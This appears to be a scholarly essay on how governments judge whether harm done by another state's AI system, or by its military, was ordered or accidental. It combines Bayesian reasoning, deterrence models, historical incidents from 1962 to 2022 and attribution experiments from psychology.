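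B would learn most from evidence that innocent states can easily provide and guilty ones can't. Suppose A names the faulty version of its software, and B's engineers run it against a spare crane controller and watch the controller crash. If half of innocent states could offer such a demonstration and only 5% of guilty ones could fake it, the likelihood ratio would be 10. The odds of a malfunction at the port would rise from 1:9 to 10:9, a probability of about 53%, and B should hold back.

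B can multiply likelihood ratios like this only if the pieces of evidence are independent given each explanation. A government that ordered an attack and prepared a fake bug to explain it would probably also have picked a target that a malfunction could plausibly have hit. B would then count one deception as two separate reasons to believe in a malfunction.

### Attackers who imitate malfunctions

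So far the likelihood ratios have stayed fixed, but attackers can change them. Suppose governments notice that victims forgive intrusions that hit something pointless, and start adding a pointless target, such as a swimming pool, to some of their target lists. If 40% of ordered acts now include a pointless target, up from 10%, the likelihood ratio drops from 6 to 1.5. An intrusion that hits a swimming pool is then only 27% likely to be a malfunction. B still holds back, despite being 73% sure the act was ordered, so 32 of the 80 ordered acts go unpunished instead of 8.

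Attackers can keep faking the sign until about 45% of ordered acts carry it. Past that point, an accurate government that knows the new figures also retaliates when swimming pools are hit, and it punishes all 20 genuine malfunctions. Neither the attackers nor the states whose software really failed can then use malfunction as an excuse. A sign keeps its value better when attackers would have to give up a lot to fake it. An attacker can easily add a swimming pool to an attack on a port, but attacking the pool instead of the port would defeat the purpose of the attack.

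Governments have worked hard to create innocent explanations. *Cover Stories* (Joseph and Malis, 2025) analyses cases in which a government takes a public action that it privately expects to fail, so that audiences will credit that action with what a covert one achieves. Its main case is the American operation against President Árbenz of Guatemala in 1954. By analogy, A might publicly recall a faulty software update a week before shutting the port.

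Missing evidence can also provide an excuse. In an example from Baliga and colleagues, the United States discovers a snippet of code that only North Korea uses. The snippet proves North Korea's guilt, but it appears in only a quarter of North Korean attacks. When an apparent North Korean attack lacks the snippet, American officials now have more reason to suspect a false alarm, so they retaliate after such ambiguous evidence only a third of the time, down from two thirds. North Korea responds by attacking in 33% of its opportunities, up from 25%. The discovery would have helped the Americans if North Korea had not known about it. Similarly, if B's investigators announced that ordered intrusions often leave a human operator's login, every intrusion without one would look a little more like a malfunction, and A could plan accordingly.

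The base rate can change too. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's basic deterrence game, a peaceful act sometimes looks like an attack, and the would-be attacker knows how often. If it never attacked, the victim would dismiss every alarm as false and attacking would become safe, but if it always attacked, the victim would always retaliate. The attacker therefore attacks just often enough that an alarm leaves the victim at its threshold for retaliating. With a threshold of 75%, their formula gives an attack probability of 13% if peaceful acts look like attacks 5% of the time, and 23% if they do 10% of the time. The victim also retaliates more often as false alarms become more common, because a state that risks punishment even when it is peaceful has less reason to stay peaceful, so the victim has to make attacking riskier to deter it.

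If malfunctions act like those false alarms, unreliable AI would do harm both through the malfunctions themselves and through the ordered attacks hidden among them. Conversely, Baliga and colleagues prove that fewer false alarms always strengthen deterrence in their model. The comparison is imperfect, because a false alarm in these models does no damage, whereas a malfunction can close a port. The models also assume that the attacker knows the victim's costs and error rates, which A's leaders could at best guess.

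So far, attackers who disguise themselves have mostly posed as other states. Baliga and colleagues find that an attacker does best to imitate a rival that is known to be aggressive and whose attacks are easy to detect and identify, because evidence pointing to such a rival is convincing. If the same logic holds for feigned malfunctions, attackers will copy common faults that leave well-known traces. A fault that nobody has seen before would then be slightly better evidence of innocence, if B's engineers could confirm it.

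### The case for suspicion

The 75% threshold assumes that a mistaken reprisal is the worse error. Many governments would rank the errors the other way, and Jervis accepted that such a government may have no reason to correct its suspicions. If W = 1 and L = 3 in the example, an unanswered attack becomes the worse error and the threshold drops to 25%. In the swimming pool case, the accurate government thinks an order only 40% likely, but it is right to retaliate, even though it knows it is probably punishing a malfunction. Its losses over the 100 incidents total 20 if it retaliates every time, and would total 32 if it did not retaliate when the target was pointless.

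The defence is sound, but a government can easily abuse it by underestimating W. Jervis recalls Richard Perle, later an assistant secretary of defence, arguing that the United States should build up its arms whenever it was in doubt about Soviet intentions. If the Russians were aggressive, it would need the weapons, and if they weren't, it would only have wasted money. Perle's argument leaves out how a peaceful Soviet Union would react to an American arms build-up. B makes the same mistake if it sets W at 1 because cutting A's network cables is cheap. An innocent A might respond by seizing B's fishing fleet. If that raises W to 9 while L stays at 3, the threshold is back at 75%.

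The simple formula also leaves out third parties. If B always blames A, any other state with a grudge against B can attack without fear of retaliation. Wolitzky told MIT News that if his first instinct after every cyberattack were to retaliate against Russia and China, North Korea and Iran could attack with impunity.

Deterrence is another respectable reason for a government to retaliate on weak evidence. In the model by Baliga and colleagues, a state deters more attacks if it can commit in advance to retaliate more readily than it will want to after an attack. If B has such a doctrine, it might retaliate when it thinks there is only a 60% chance that the attack was ordered, because backing down would invite the next one. But the doctrine shouldn't be made harsher across the board, because in the same model the best commitment after some ambiguous signals may be to retaliate less.

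A milder response makes a mistake less harmful, but it can also backfire. In the same model, giving the victim a weaker weapon sometimes leaves it worse off, because it uses that weapon in cases where it would otherwise have used the stronger one, and attackers have less to fear. Jervis thought states should look for policies that will not fail disastrously if their assumptions are wrong, but he admitted that neither decision-makers nor academics had fully worked out how to do this.

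### Telling caution from bias

Suppose two governments both retaliate over the swimming pool. One assumes the 2% base rate and is 89% sure of an order. The other knows the true base rate, thinks an order 40% likely, and retaliates because it dreads an unanswered attack. Someone who had only a list of their reprisals could not tell which government was biased. Other observations could separate them:

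- **Their estimates before the decision.** An intelligence assessment that puts an order at 40%, followed by a reprisal, points to caution. An estimate written afterwards is worth much less.
- **What they do when a mistake becomes more costly.** If W rises from 1 to 9 and L stays at 3, the cautious government stops retaliating and the suspicious one carries on.
- **What they would give for an inspection.** With W = 1 and L = 3, the cautious government expects to lose 0.6 by retaliating over a malfunction, and it would pay up to that much to learn the truth first. The suspicious government would pay only 0.11.
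- **How they judge other people's incidents.** If A's system wrecks something in a distant country, B has much less to lose by being wrong. If its analysts are just as sure of an order, the cost of error is a poor explanation for their certainty.

Jervis, writing about other kinds of disputes, suggested another check: people should be suspicious of their own views when beliefs with no logical connection all support the same conclusion. In Finland in the winter of 1939, those who thought it would be disastrous to give the Soviet Union a military base also believed that the Soviets would drop the demand if Finland stood firm. Those who thought a concession would do little harm also believed that the Soviets would fight. For B's cabinet, how likely it is that A gave the order and how much harm a mistaken reprisal would do are separate questions. If every minister who is sure that A gave the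 order also thinks a mistaken reprisal would do little harm, they probably haven't considered the two questions separately.

He also advised decision-makers to decide in advance what evidence would count for and against their theories. B's analysts could write down now how often they would expect an ordered act to have a pointless target, and how often they would expect a malfunction to have one. Otherwise an analyst who is sure of A's guilt can decide afterwards that the swimming pool was chosen as a diversion.

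A researcher can test that part of the reasoning without knowing the base rate. In the worked example, the odds of a malfunction should be 13.5 times higher for the swimming pool than for the port, whether a government starts from a probability of 2%, 20% or 60%. If officials who hear about the swimming pool give nearly the same odds as officials who hear about the port, they are neglecting the evidence, and no view about which error would be worse can justify that. The test requires known likelihood ratios. Nobody has reliable ones for real intrusions by AI systems, but a researcher can set them in an experiment and tell the participants what they are.

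## Diplomatic and military cases: accidents and unauthorized acts read as policy

Governments in a real crisis don't have such figures. Leaders were in roughly B's position in seven well-known incidents between 1962 and 2022. Another country's forces had harmed them, or seemed about to, and they had to judge whether anyone in authority had intended it. In four of the seven, the injured government concluded, or at least said, that the act was policy. Very few of the incidents involved a machine malfunction, so they are mostly evidence of what officials assume about other officials.

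### The U-2 over Cuba, 1962

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet missile crew without orders from Moscow shot down an American U-2 spy plane over eastern Cuba, killing its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. The historian Serhii Plokhy, writing in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reconstructs the decision from Russian documents and the recollections of Soviet officers. General Issa Pliev, who commanded the Soviet troops in Cuba, had forbidden them to fire on American planes without his direct order. But he was ill and had gone to rest after a sleepless night, and the U-2 had been photographing Soviet positions for more than an hour. When a radar operator warned that it was about to leave, Pliev's deputy for air defence, General Stepan Grechko, decided to fire. He told another deputy, General Leonid Garbuz, that they would probably both have to answer for it.

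The news reached President Kennedy's advisers, the ExComm, late that afternoon. In *October 27, 1962 ExComm Transcripts*, which come from Kennedy's own tape recordings, the president asks how to square Khrushchev's message of the night before with "the change of orders". His question presupposes that there were new orders. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, replies that he does not know how to interpret it. John McCone, the director of the CIA, calls the shot a new order in defiance of Khrushchev's public statements. A speaker labelled Johnson, probably the State Department's U. Alexis Johnson, considers an unauthorized act, but only by the Cubans. He says an undisciplined Cuban crew might fire its guns, but when a Russian crew fires a missile it "is not any accident".

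Within hours, Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, went from caution to treating the shot as part of a pattern. According to the JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Eighth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962), he first said that nobody could draw any conclusion from the fact that someone had shot at an American reconnaissance plane. Once he knew that the U-2 was down, he told Kennedy that the Soviets had raised both their price and their level of action. The higher price was the removal of American missiles from Turkey, which Khrushchev had asked for in his second letter. That letter and a missile that two generals in Cuba had fired without Khrushchev's knowledge now looked like one decision to get tough.

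The advisers could imagine a divided Soviet government. Thompson wondered whether colleagues had overruled Khrushchev on the second letter. Vice President Lyndon Johnson, worried about low-level flights at night, pictured "some crazy Russian captain" pulling a trigger. In the published transcript of that session, nobody suggests that an officer like that had already shot down Anderson.

They made more allowance for their own side. At the same meeting, Secretary of State Dean Rusk reported that another U-2 had strayed over the Soviet Union because of a navigational error, and the summary record shows no sign that anyone doubted it. The National Security Archive (2022) quotes Kennedy as saying during the crisis that there is "always some SOB who doesn't get the word", which historians usually take as his reaction to that flight. This contrast is better evidence for Jervis's explanation than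 the mistake about Anderson's plane, because the same people judged both incidents on the same afternoon.

Given what the ExComm knew, an order was the more likely explanation for the shot. The Americans believed that Soviet troops controlled these missiles, and McNamara reported that the radar needed to guide them had been on while the U-2 was overhead. Nobody in Moscow disowned the shot either. *Memorandum for Dean Rusk on Meeting with Anatoly F. Dobrynin* (Kennedy, 1962) records that Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador about it at a meeting that began at 7:45 that evening. *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry* (Dobrynin, 1962) reports that the ambassador responded by asking what right American planes had to be over Cuba. He probably could not have said that the shot was unauthorized, because the defence minister's written report to Khrushchev is timed about eight hours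 after the meeting.

That report would not have helped much. *Memorandum from S. P. Ivanov and R. Malinovsky to N. S. Khrushchev* (1962) explained the shot as a way to keep the photographs out of American hands. It did not mention that the shot broke orders or name the officers who had decided on it. Anyone relying on the memorandum alone would have taken the shot for policy. Khrushchev did learn the truth somehow, since his aide Oleg Troianovsky recalled his alarm that a middle-ranking commander had given the order. Pliev received a mild reproach for being "too hasty". In the port example, A's first internal report might likewise describe the shutdown as an operation with a sensible aim, written by people who would rather not say they had lost control of their system.

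Kennedy did not retaliate that day. General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted to bomb the missile site the next morning, but Kennedy decided to send unescorted reconnaissance planes first. According to the JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Ninth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962), he said at nine that evening that if the Soviets fired on those planes too, the United States should destroy the missile sites from the air once he knew the result of the UN secretary-general's talks with the Russians. Khrushchev agreed to withdraw his missiles the next day. Plokhy thinks the shootdown pushed both leaders towards a settlement, because it looked to Kennedy like an escalation and Khrushchev knew he had not chosen to escalate.

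### Korean Air Lines 007, 1983

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean Air Lines 747 that had strayed into Soviet airspace over Kamchatka and Sakhalin, killing all 269 people on board. Each government saw itself as the injured party, the United States because of the deaths and the Soviet Union because of the intrusion, and each accused the other's leaders.

The early American intelligence was tentative. The National Security Agency (1983) reported that at least one fighter based on Sakhalin had fired live missiles, and that this "may represent hostile action" against the missing airliner. By the next day, American intelligence had concluded that the Soviets thought they were chasing a US reconnaissance plane for most or all of the flight, according to a State Department official's letters described in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets May Have Erred on KAL Jet*. Air & Space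 Forces Magazine's *The Death of Korean Air Lines Flight 007* identifies the likely source of the confusion as an American RC-135, an eavesdropping aircraft that had been flying in the area.

On 2 September, however, President Reagan publicly blamed "the Soviet regime" for a barbaric act and treated it as a sign of how the Soviet Union pursued its interests, according to *The South Korean Passenger Aircraft Incident (1983)*, a review of the Soviet files (Martynov, 1992). Two days later he told congressional leaders that he had definite proof that the Soviets had intentionally shot down an unarmed civilian plane. The Los Angeles Times notes that it is unknown whether he had read the intelligence, so he may have been sincere. Either way, his accusation cannot be taken as what the American government believed.

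One group of officials reasoned much as Jervis would have recommended. In the memorandum *KAL Affair's Impact on US-Soviet Relations*, Bosworth, the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Council, sent Secretary of State George Shultz an analysis by the department's "Red Team" of Soviet specialists, which one of Shultz's staff had seen by 8 September. The specialists attributed the shootdown to rigid procedures and an ingrained obsession with security. Even if someone in Moscow had approved it, they wrote, it was probably not "a matter of high policy". They thought it even less likely that the military was trying to undermine the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, so they did not infer a different hidden plan instead. This fits Jervis's idea that people who know a foreign government well are less likely to see everything it does as planned, though one paper by a few experts is weak evidence.

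The shootdown also falls between an ordered act and an unauthorized one. Soviet officers ordered the pilot to fire, and they were following standing rules. The Red Team had heard that even a regimental officer could order the destruction of an intruding military aircraft. The shootdown could therefore have happened without Moscow's leaders deciding anything about this plane and without anyone disobeying them. An AI system could put A's leaders in the same position. Suppose they had authorized it months earlier to disable any military target it found, and it then classified B's container port as one. B would be wrong to think either that A's leaders chose the port or that the system ignored its instructions. In the Soviet case, a later American reply to a letter of August 1986, released by the CIA, sensibly blamed a policy that put Soviet airspace above the safety of air travel, and conceded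 that nobody would ever know exactly what the pilot and his controller had been thinking.

Moscow's accusation against Washington is a purer example of what Jervis described. The Soviets said the airliner had been on a planned intelligence mission. Martynov quotes a note to the State Department that held America's leaders responsible whether or not they knew of each such flight in advance. That claim alone would have been defensible, but the note went on to say that events left no doubt that "higher authorities" had approved this one. Much of the evidence was the speed of the American reaction, which the Soviet government thought must have been scripted. Two and a half weeks after the shootdown, according to the CIA (1983), Moscow was still adding details to its story of a scheme run from the highest levels of the US administration.

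Soviet leaders had an obvious motive to say all this even if they did not believe it. They also hid the aircraft's flight recorders in military archives for almost ten years, according to the South China Morning Post's *KAL 007*, which might suggest that they knew their story was false. A secret memorandum that Russia later released is some evidence that they did believe it. In it, the defence minister and the head of the KGB still described the flight to Andropov as an American provocation, and they advised him to keep the recorders hidden because both sides could use the data to support their own version. However, the KGB chief had reasons not to contradict in writing what he had already told Andropov.

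In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin handed over the Soviet files, including a transcript of the flight recorder tape, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). The UN's civil aviation agency concluded in 1993 that the crew had probably left the autopilot on the wrong setting and failed to notice for more than five hours, an apparent error that Moscow had interpreted as a conspiracy.

### Iran Air 655 and the embassy in Belgrade

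On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats, and its crew mistook the airliner for a fighter diving towards them. The US Navy's inquiry found that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the plane as climbing. Crew members under stress reported that it was descending, and the captain, not anyone in Washington, decided to fire on it.

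Iran's government called the shootdown a deliberate crime. Its officials argued that a ship with such advanced equipment could not have confused an airliner with a fighter. The United States did little to help its case that the shootdown was an accident. It expressed regret, but its first account wrongly placed the airliner outside the normal air corridor, and it took years to acknowledge that the ship had been in Iranian waters. The captain received a medal in 1990 for his time in command. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million, without admitting legal liability.

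Iran's leaders' private views are much less certain. About two weeks after the shootdown, they accepted a UN ceasefire in their war with Iraq. Many accounts say they took the attack as a sign that the United States was about to enter the war openly on Iraq's side, and that this helped persuade Ayatollah Khomeini to accept. If so, the misreading helped end the war. But Iran had also lost important ground that spring, and leaders who already wanted to stop may have found American aggression a more respectable reason than defeat. Tehran's records are closed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the leaders really expected the United States to enter the war or only used the attack to justify the ceasefire.

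The bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade differs from the other cases because American leaders had ordered a strike on that building, though by the CIA director's account they did not know it was the embassy. On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber hit the embassy with five satellite-guided bombs and killed three Chinese journalists. The director, George Tenet, told Congress that July that his agency had meant to select a Yugoslav arms-procurement office a few hundred metres away. Its officers had used an unsuitable method to estimate the office's position from its street address, and the databases that should have caught the error still listed the embassy at its old site.

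NATO admitted the error within a day, and President Clinton apologized publicly. Beijing rejected the explanation, both then and in June, when an American envoy presented it in detail. It suspended military contacts and talks on human rights, and crowds stoned the US embassy. In a purported record of a meeting on 8 May, published abroad under the pseudonym Zong Hairen, the top Chinese leaders treated the bombing as deliberate. If the record is genuine, they held the same view in private as in public, but nobody outside the Chinese leadership can check it.

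The American account is also disputed. In October 1999 the British newspaper the Observer, citing unnamed NATO sources, reported that the Americans had bombed the embassy deliberately because it was relaying signals for the Yugoslav army. Washington and London denied this, and no document has emerged to prove it. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others in 2000, which fits a mistake better than a deliberate strike, but most of the targeting records remain secret. If the Observer was right, Beijing correctly read the bombing as intentional, and the case is not an example of an accident mistaken for policy.

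Iran and China both argued that the American military was too competent to have made such a mistake, and the argument has some merit. A skilled military makes fewer mistakes per mission, so any given strike is more likely to be intentional. But it may also fly far more missions. NATO aircraft flew about 38,000 sorties over Yugoslavia, and at a rate of one grave targeting error in 10,000 they would have made three or four. China saw only the sortie that hit its embassy. B could make the same mistake if it saw A's system reach the port but not the thousands of networks the system had harmlessly mapped before that. A stronger reputation for engineering would make it harder for A to persuade B that its software had failed.

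### Three incidents that leaders did not treat as attacks

On 25 January 1995 scientists launched a research rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. Russian early-warning radar detected it, and it climbed like a missile launched from an American submarine. Norway had notified Moscow weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crews. The alarm went up to President Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within minutes the radar operators could see that the rocket was not heading for Russia, and the alert ended. Some writers consider this one of the moments the world came closest to nuclear war. Others suspect that Yeltsin exaggerated the episode to look commanding while his war in Chechnya was going badly.

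On 9 March 2022 an Indian cruise missile flew into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu, where it damaged property but killed nobody. Pakistan's military disclosed the intrusion the next day. On 11 March India admitted that it had fired the missile and blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. In August, after an inquiry, the Indian air force instead attributed the launch to human error and dismissed three officers for departing from procedure.

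Pakistan did not accept the first explanation and demanded a joint investigation. Its national security adviser said that someone should establish whether the launch was inadvertent or "something more intentional". The foreign ministry asked whether India's armed forces or "rogue elements" had been handling the missile. The question was partly a taunt about how India looked after its weapons, but it meant that within three days Pakistan's government had raised the possibility that its main enemy's launch was unauthorized. Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that Pakistan had prepared a similar strike but held back because an early assessment suggested that something was amiss. There is no public record of what Pakistan's generals believed in the first hour.

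On 15 November 2022, during one of Russia's largest missile attacks on Ukraine, a missile hit a grain facility in the Polish village of Przewodów and killed two men. The Associated Press, citing an unnamed American intelligence official, reported that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland, and later withdrew the story. Poland raised the readiness of some military units. Within hours, President Biden said that the trajectory made a launch from Russia unlikely. The next day Poland's president, Andrzej Duda, said that the missile was probably a stray Ukrainian interceptor and that he saw no sign of an intentional attack. Ukraine's president at first insisted that the missile was not Ukrainian, but Polish investigators later concluded that it was, according to the Polish press. Interceptors are supposed to destroy themselves when they miss, and this one apparently did not, which makes Przewodów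 the closest of the seven cases to a machine malfunction.

### Why these governments held back

The cases differ in several ways that might explain the different verdicts.

| Incident | Deaths | Acting state's explanation | What the injured side could track | Its verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-2, 1962 | 1 | None during the crisis | That a Soviet missile site was active | Ordered (private) |
| KAL 007, 1983 (US view) | 269 | Denial, then a claim that it was a spy plane | Soviet radio traffic | Knowing attack (public), mistaken identity (intelligence) |
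| Iran Air 655, 1988 | 290 | Same-day admission, with errors | Little | Deliberate (public) |
| Belgrade embassy, 1999 | 3 | Admission within a day | Little | Deliberate (public) |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | 0 | Advance notice that went astray | The rocket's path | No attack |
| Indian missile, 2022 | 0 | Admission after two days | The missile's path | Left open |
| Przewodów, 2022 | 2 | Ukrainian denial | The missile's path | Stray interceptor |

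A quick admission may not convince the victim that an act was an accident, and the victim may reach that conclusion without one. The Americans admitted the Belgrade bombing within a day, but China did not believe them. Poland concluded that a missile strike was an accident even though the state that had fired the missile denied it. An admission may still be worth making, since silence gives the victim more time to invent a reason for the act.

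Low damage probably helped. Pakistan could wait for an explanation because nobody had died and no second missile followed. But the Belgrade bombing killed only one more person than the missile in Poland did, so the number of deaths cannot explain the difference between those two cases, although an embassy has a symbolic importance that a grain store lacks.

Independent tracking was present in all three cases of restraint, and in two of them it made the judgement much easier than B's would be. Russia needed to know where the rocket was going and Poland needed to know where the missile had come from. Radar can show both without anyone having to guess at decisions inside a foreign government. B already knows that A's system closed the port, but its investigators would need to find out whether anyone ordered the closure, which radar can't show. Of the three cases, only the Indian missile left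 the injured side with the same problem as B, and Pakistan never said that it was satisfied.

A prior expectation of accidents may have mattered most in Poland, where Ukrainian crews were firing interceptors near the border that afternoon and some were bound to miss. In the Indian case, the evidence itself suggested an accident. A single missile without an explosive warhead, fired in peacetime at no particular target, serves almost no military purpose. The Norwegian rocket was more ambiguous, because Russian planners worried that an American attack might open with one missile, detonated at high altitude to blind their radars.

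The Polish case is also complicated by Poland's partnership with Ukraine. Once Polish officials knew that the missile was Ukrainian, they had no reason to suspect a deliberate attack on a farming village. Governments that see a hostile plan behind a rival's accident and a mistake behind a friend's may be reasoning from hostility rather than from a belief about central control. A stray missile from a rival that had just as many interceptors in the air would be a better comparison.

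A government's restraint is also weak evidence that it believed an act was accidental. None of the injured governments openly responded with force, even those that were sure the act was deliberate. Kennedy thought the Soviets had changed their orders, but he still waited. In several of these incidents both sides had nuclear weapons, and a mistaken reprisal could have been ruinous, so the quiet outcomes of 1995 and 2022 do not prove that leaders readily believe in accidents.

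### Archival studies of how governments judge intentions

Yarhi-Milo (2013), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, studied which evidence leaders and intelligence agencies use when they assess an adversary's long-term intentions. Instead of arguing from famous incidents, she read what officials wrote week after week, using more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, along with interviews. Her cases were British judgements of Nazi Germany before the Second World War and American judgements of the Soviet Union during Carter's presidency and Reagan's second term.

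Two of the explanations she tested assume that observers are fairly rational. In the first, observers judge a state's intentions by actions that require a sacrifice, such as withdrawing from a foreign war, because a state with bad intentions would be reluctant to make that sacrifice just to create a false impression. In the second, they judge by military strength. In her own explanation, the selective attention thesis, the evidence used depends on the observer. Political leaders pick out evidence that fits their expectations and theories or that is vivid, especially their impressions from meeting the other side's leaders in person. Intelligence agencies concentrate on the adversary's weapons, because counting weapons is their expertise. She found that the three cases fitted this thesis better than either of the others.

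Yarhi-Milo sorted judgements by whether the observer thought the adversary was expansionist, opportunistic or content with the status quo, so her study does not test perception of centralization. An official could put the Soviet Union in any of these categories while believing that its generals acted independently. The study also does not show that observers exaggerate hostility, because she deliberately left aside whether they were right. She explains that answering that question would first require establishing what the leaders of Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union really intended.

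She expects hawkish leaders to dismiss an adversary's reassuring gesture as a trick, or as a product of its domestic politics or economic troubles. The second explanation acknowledges that the rival has internal politics. If hawks see bargaining and budget pressures behind conciliatory acts but only strategy behind harmful ones, their apparent belief in central control is really a belief in the rival's hostility. Researchers could test this in the same archives by coding how officials explained the adversary's welcome and unwelcome acts. Officials who overestimate central control should attribute both kinds to orders from the top.

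Her distinction between vivid and colourless evidence also suggests a problem in the port case. Proof that A's software failed would probably consist of logs, code and a test on a spare crane controller, the sort of evidence she expects leaders to undervalue. B's prime minister might give more weight to how A's president sounded on the phone. But her theory is about judgements of long-term aims, and a leader might handle a single incident differently.

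Other archival work has a similar gap. Jervis discusses Ernest May's argument that before 1914 governments read their rivals' intentions more accurately than their military capabilities, and doubts that they read even the intentions well. He also mentions a quantitative analysis of governments' internal memoranda from 1914, which found more pessimism about the coming war than historians had assumed, though he has reservations about its methods. It is therefore possible to count what officials wrote, but these researchers counted other things.

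In the same essay, Jervis proposed a more relevant study, which would examine whether governments misjudge each other more often because they misread the other's situation than because they misread its motives. In the incidents of 1962, 1983 and 1999, the injured side did not know about a sick general, an autopilot switch or an out-of-date database, and it inferred a motive instead.

### How the cases were chosen

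Correct judgements rarely become famous, so the four apparent misreadings and three cases of restraint do not amount to an error rate of four in seven. The three cases of restraint became famous only because the wrong judgement would have been catastrophic.

The effect can be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that victims mistook 20 out of 200 harmful incidents for policy when no government had ordered any of them, and judged the other 180 correctly. Suppose historians write about three quarters of the mistakes and one in twenty of the correct judgements. The literature will contain 15 mistakes and 9 correct judgements. A reader would conclude that victims misjudge such incidents more than 60% of the time, when the true figure is 10%.

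The list also includes no incident in which, on the best available evidence, the acting state's leaders decided on the harm. A careful government might misjudge all seven incidents, just as a biased one would, so adding more accidents would not help tell the two apart. A researcher would need to add incidents that leaders did order, then check whether victims were less sure that leaders were behind the unordered ones. Histories of surprise attacks and covert operations describe many ordered acts, but historians generally study them to explain why the victim was caught off guard.

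Later evidence can change how a case is classified. The judgement about the U-2 looked correct until former Soviet officials and officers began to say otherwise, and a single document could show that the judgement about Belgrade, now thought mistaken, was correct. Cases are likely to stay misclassified when the acting state has kept its files closed, and foreigners may also be quickest to imagine such states as tightly controlled.

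A fairer sample would include every instance of one type of event, however the victim interpreted it. Missiles and military aircraft that cross a border without permission would be a reasonable choice, since air forces log them. For each crossing, the researcher would record what the government whose border was crossed said and did, and look for evidence of who had decided on the crossing. However, most of the logs are secret, and a government that decided overnight that an intrusion meant nothing may have left no record of why.

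## Laboratory experiments: how people infer intention and see groups as one

In an experiment, psychologists decide what happened and who intended it, so they don't need the archives to find out. Their experiments rarely concern governments. But to blame A's leaders for the port, B's officials must take some ordinary mental steps, such as deciding that somebody intended the harm and treating A as one actor. Researchers have studied these steps separately, often with students as participants.

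Many published findings in psychology have not held up when other researchers repeated the work. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated 28 published findings with 15,305 participants from 36 countries and territories, about half of whom took part in each experiment. Only 15 findings clearly replicated in the original direction. The project measured most effects with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The median effect was 0.60 in the original studies and 0.15 in the repeated ones. The two largest effects that survived are both relevant to the port.

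### Character and circumstances

Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, asked people to estimate what a speaker or writer really believed. In the best-known version, outlined in Carleton College's *Jones & Harris (1967)*, 51 Duke University students read a short essay for or against Fidel Castro. Some learned that the writer had chosen the side, and others that a course instructor had assigned it. On a scale from 10 (against Castro) to 70 (for him), students rated the views of writers who had chosen to defend him at about 60 on average, and the views of those who had chosen to attack him at about 17. When the instructor had chosen the side, the averages were 44 and 23. The gap only halved, although it should have disappeared if an assigned essay reveals nothing about its writer.

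Psychologists call this tendency correspondence bias. Klein and colleagues tested it by showing 7,197 people essays about the death penalty and telling them that the writer had not chosen which side to argue. On a 15-point scale of support for the death penalty, participants still rated the views of the writer who argued for it at 11.0 and those of the writer who argued against it at 4.5 (d = 1.82). The effect appeared in every sample and was about as large outside rich Western democracies as inside them, although an earlier comparison had found it much weaker in Japan than in the United States.

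The participants' reasoning was somewhat reasonable. Somebody who strongly opposes the death penalty would struggle to write a good essay in its favour, and participants drew stronger conclusions from essays they found more persuasive. But an essay's persuasiveness seems too weak a clue to justify such a large gap.

Jervis described officials who don't see the muddle inside another government, whereas the readers in these experiments knew about the assignment and still made too little allowance for it. The experiments therefore suggest that better information might not fully correct B's judgement. If A proved that a standing order had left its duty officer no choice, B might still conclude that the officer wanted the port shut. Correspondence bias would lead B to the same conclusion about A's leaders only if B already thought of A as one person.

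Jervis also argued that officials recognise bargaining and confusion at home but overlook them abroad. Textbooks long taught that individuals do something similar, explaining their own acts by circumstances and other people's by character. In 2006 the psychologist Bertram Malle pooled 173 published studies of this idea and found almost no effect, with averages between −0.016 and 0.095. When he corrected for possible publication bias, the tendency of journals to prefer positive results, the average fell to zero. For decades, psychologists had cited a handful of supportive studies and ignored many contrary ones.

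Malle did find the expected difference for bad events, but for good events it ran the other way. People tended to blame their own failures on circumstances and credit themselves for their successes, and were less generous to others. This is a problem for Jervis's explanation, because unfamiliarity with the other side's circumstances should distort judgements of its good and bad acts alike. B might still judge A more harshly than itself over the port, since that is a bad event, but vanity would explain this at least as well as ignorance of A's circumstances. Vanity could equally explain why Kennedy's advisers accepted that a navigational error had sent their own plane off course but attributed the Soviet missile to new orders.

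*Perceptions of Behavioral Consistency* reports a narrower finding that fits Jervis better. Both members of each pair of participants described one of the two and rated how consistent that person's behaviour was. People saw their own behaviour as more variable than their partners did. On average they also predicted this difference correctly, while their partners were unaware of it. If governments are similar, A's officials may expect B to see too much consistency in A's conduct, and B may not notice that it is doing so. Jervis's seventh hypothesis, by contrast, is that actors do not realise what impression they give. The comparison with governments is limited, however, because rating a friend's traits is very different from interpreting a week of naval incidents.

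### Whether people assume intention by default

Rosset (2008), in *It's no accident*, proposed that people take every human action as intentional at first and see an accident only after further thought. She gave participants sentences that could describe a deliberate act or an accident, such as "He set the house on fire", and asked which was more likely. The half who had to answer quickly judged more of the actions to be deliberate than the other half did. In another experiment, people read 12 sentences and judged either whether each action was intentional or whether it was pleasant. Those who had judged intention later remembered more of the unintentional actions, which would make sense if recognising an accident takes extra mental work.

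If she is right, B's night-shift officer would assume an attack, and the engineers would have to persuade everyone otherwise in the morning. Her view would also give Jervis's explanation a starting point, since observers would suspect a purpose without needing a reason to.

The evidence for this is poor, though. Hughes and Sandry (2012), in *Intentional Inferences are Not More Likely Than Unintentional Ones*, compared hurried and unhurried judgements again and found that the hurried group answered "on purpose" no more often. Participants also answered faster and more consistently about unintentional actions, the reverse of what one would expect if judging an action unintentional required an extra step.

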